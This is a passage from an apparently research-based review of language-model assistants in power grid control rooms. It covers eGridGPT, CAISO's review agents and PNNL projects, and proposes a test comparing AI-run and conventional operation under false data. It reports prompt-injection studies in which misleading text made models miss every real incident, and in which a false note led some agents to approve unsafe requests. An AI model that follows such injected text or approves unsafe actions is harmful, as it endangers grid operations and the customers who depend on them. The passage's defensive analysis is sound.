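The study still suggests that an attack could be contained by limiting how far each company may change its output in one step. This would reduce the harm from a bad choice, whether it came from chance or from false data. When the limit was too strict, however, the grid stayed far below its best result, as the third row of the table shows.

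### Language-model assistants in control rooms

Large language models, which produce text by predicting likely words, are entering control rooms as advisers. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant under development at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. When an operator asks a question, the assistant uses live grid data and written procedures to propose actions. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, tests the proposals and removes harmful ones. The operator chooses from the rest, and the assistant can't carry out an action itself.

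In the first test, a clerical one, the assistant matched the different names that departments often use for the same equipment. It finished within a minute, while staff usually need several weeks. The result shows that the assistant can save time, but it is little evidence of how good its advice would be in an emergency.

Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, also propose using such a system to sort alarms. They estimate that operators in Texas may have faced more than 100,000 alarms a day during the winter storm of 2021, compared with about 1,000 normally. Sorting them could help staff find the real problem sooner. The system would also influence what staff see, so an attacker who misled it might hide a warning without touching the alarm.

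*Connecting Minds* (Chen and Anderson, 2025), from PNNL, lists twenty possible uses of language models for electric utilities, including five in grid operations. The laboratory's 2026 work is still at the testing stage. AZoM reports that PNNL researchers will use a simulated control room to study AI that could advise operators on where to send power, which parts of the grid to isolate and what kind of generation to use. A related project with Amazon Web Services will test tools that combine language models with knowledge of physics, partly to reduce invented answers.

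California's grid operator, CAISO, has gone further and uses several language-model agents to review requests to take plants and lines out of service, according to Salah Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro reports that the agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes each night, and human reviewers make the final decisions. He works for OATI, the company that supplies the system, and gives no results from tests with false data. He also reports PNNL's warning that old or poorly managed data could lead agents to wrong answers and potentially contribute to cascading failures.

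*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a grid control room. GridOptions, which is not a language model, suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, and operators keep full control.

Language models may treat text in a document as an instruction, a risk that numerical forecasters don't have. Li, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, asked five models to decide which of 423 short news messages reported incidents at renewable energy plants. Without an attack, the models were right 89% to 94% of the time. Adding misleading text to every message could make all five miss every real incident.

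The models in that test, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, are now old and worked from a simple prompt. Newer systems may resist such text better. In Xia's more recent experiments with Claude models, the agents often compared the grid data with independent readings without being told to, but a false note still led some of them to approve unsafe requests. A mandatory check outside the agent blocked nearly all of these.

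When Xia gave agents the check as a tool, they used it in 93% to 100% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. The check had missed the remaining failures. A digital twin like eGridGPT's could also miss failures if it took its starting conditions from the same false data as the assistant.

### A comparison under the same attack

No published study appears to compare AI-run and conventional grid operation under the same false data. The two closest studies each cover part of that comparison. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) tested rule-based and learned agents on the same simulated grids, but did not falsify their data. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) measured how disturbances affected a learned agent on a 14-bus grid, but compared the results only with the agent's own undisturbed performance.

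A direct test would give the same grid, weather and false data to a conventional control room and an AI-run one. Researchers would also need to run both without an attack, so that they could calculate

added harm from AI = (AI with attack − AI without attack) − (conventional with attack − conventional without attack)

Suppose conventional operation leaves customers short of 20 MWh without an attack and 120 MWh with one, while AI-run operation leaves them short of 5 MWh and 115 MWh. The attack adds 10 MWh more to the shortfall under AI-run operation, but the total shortfall is still smaller. Which operation is better would then depend on how often attacks occur and what each operation costs to run.

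The test should let each operation set its reserve from its own ordinary forecast errors, because equal reserves would hide the effect of cutting reserves. It should include trained dispatchers who don't know which days contain an attack. The attacker should be able to adapt to each operation, since Xia's checks looked much stronger against a general attack than against one designed to defeat them.
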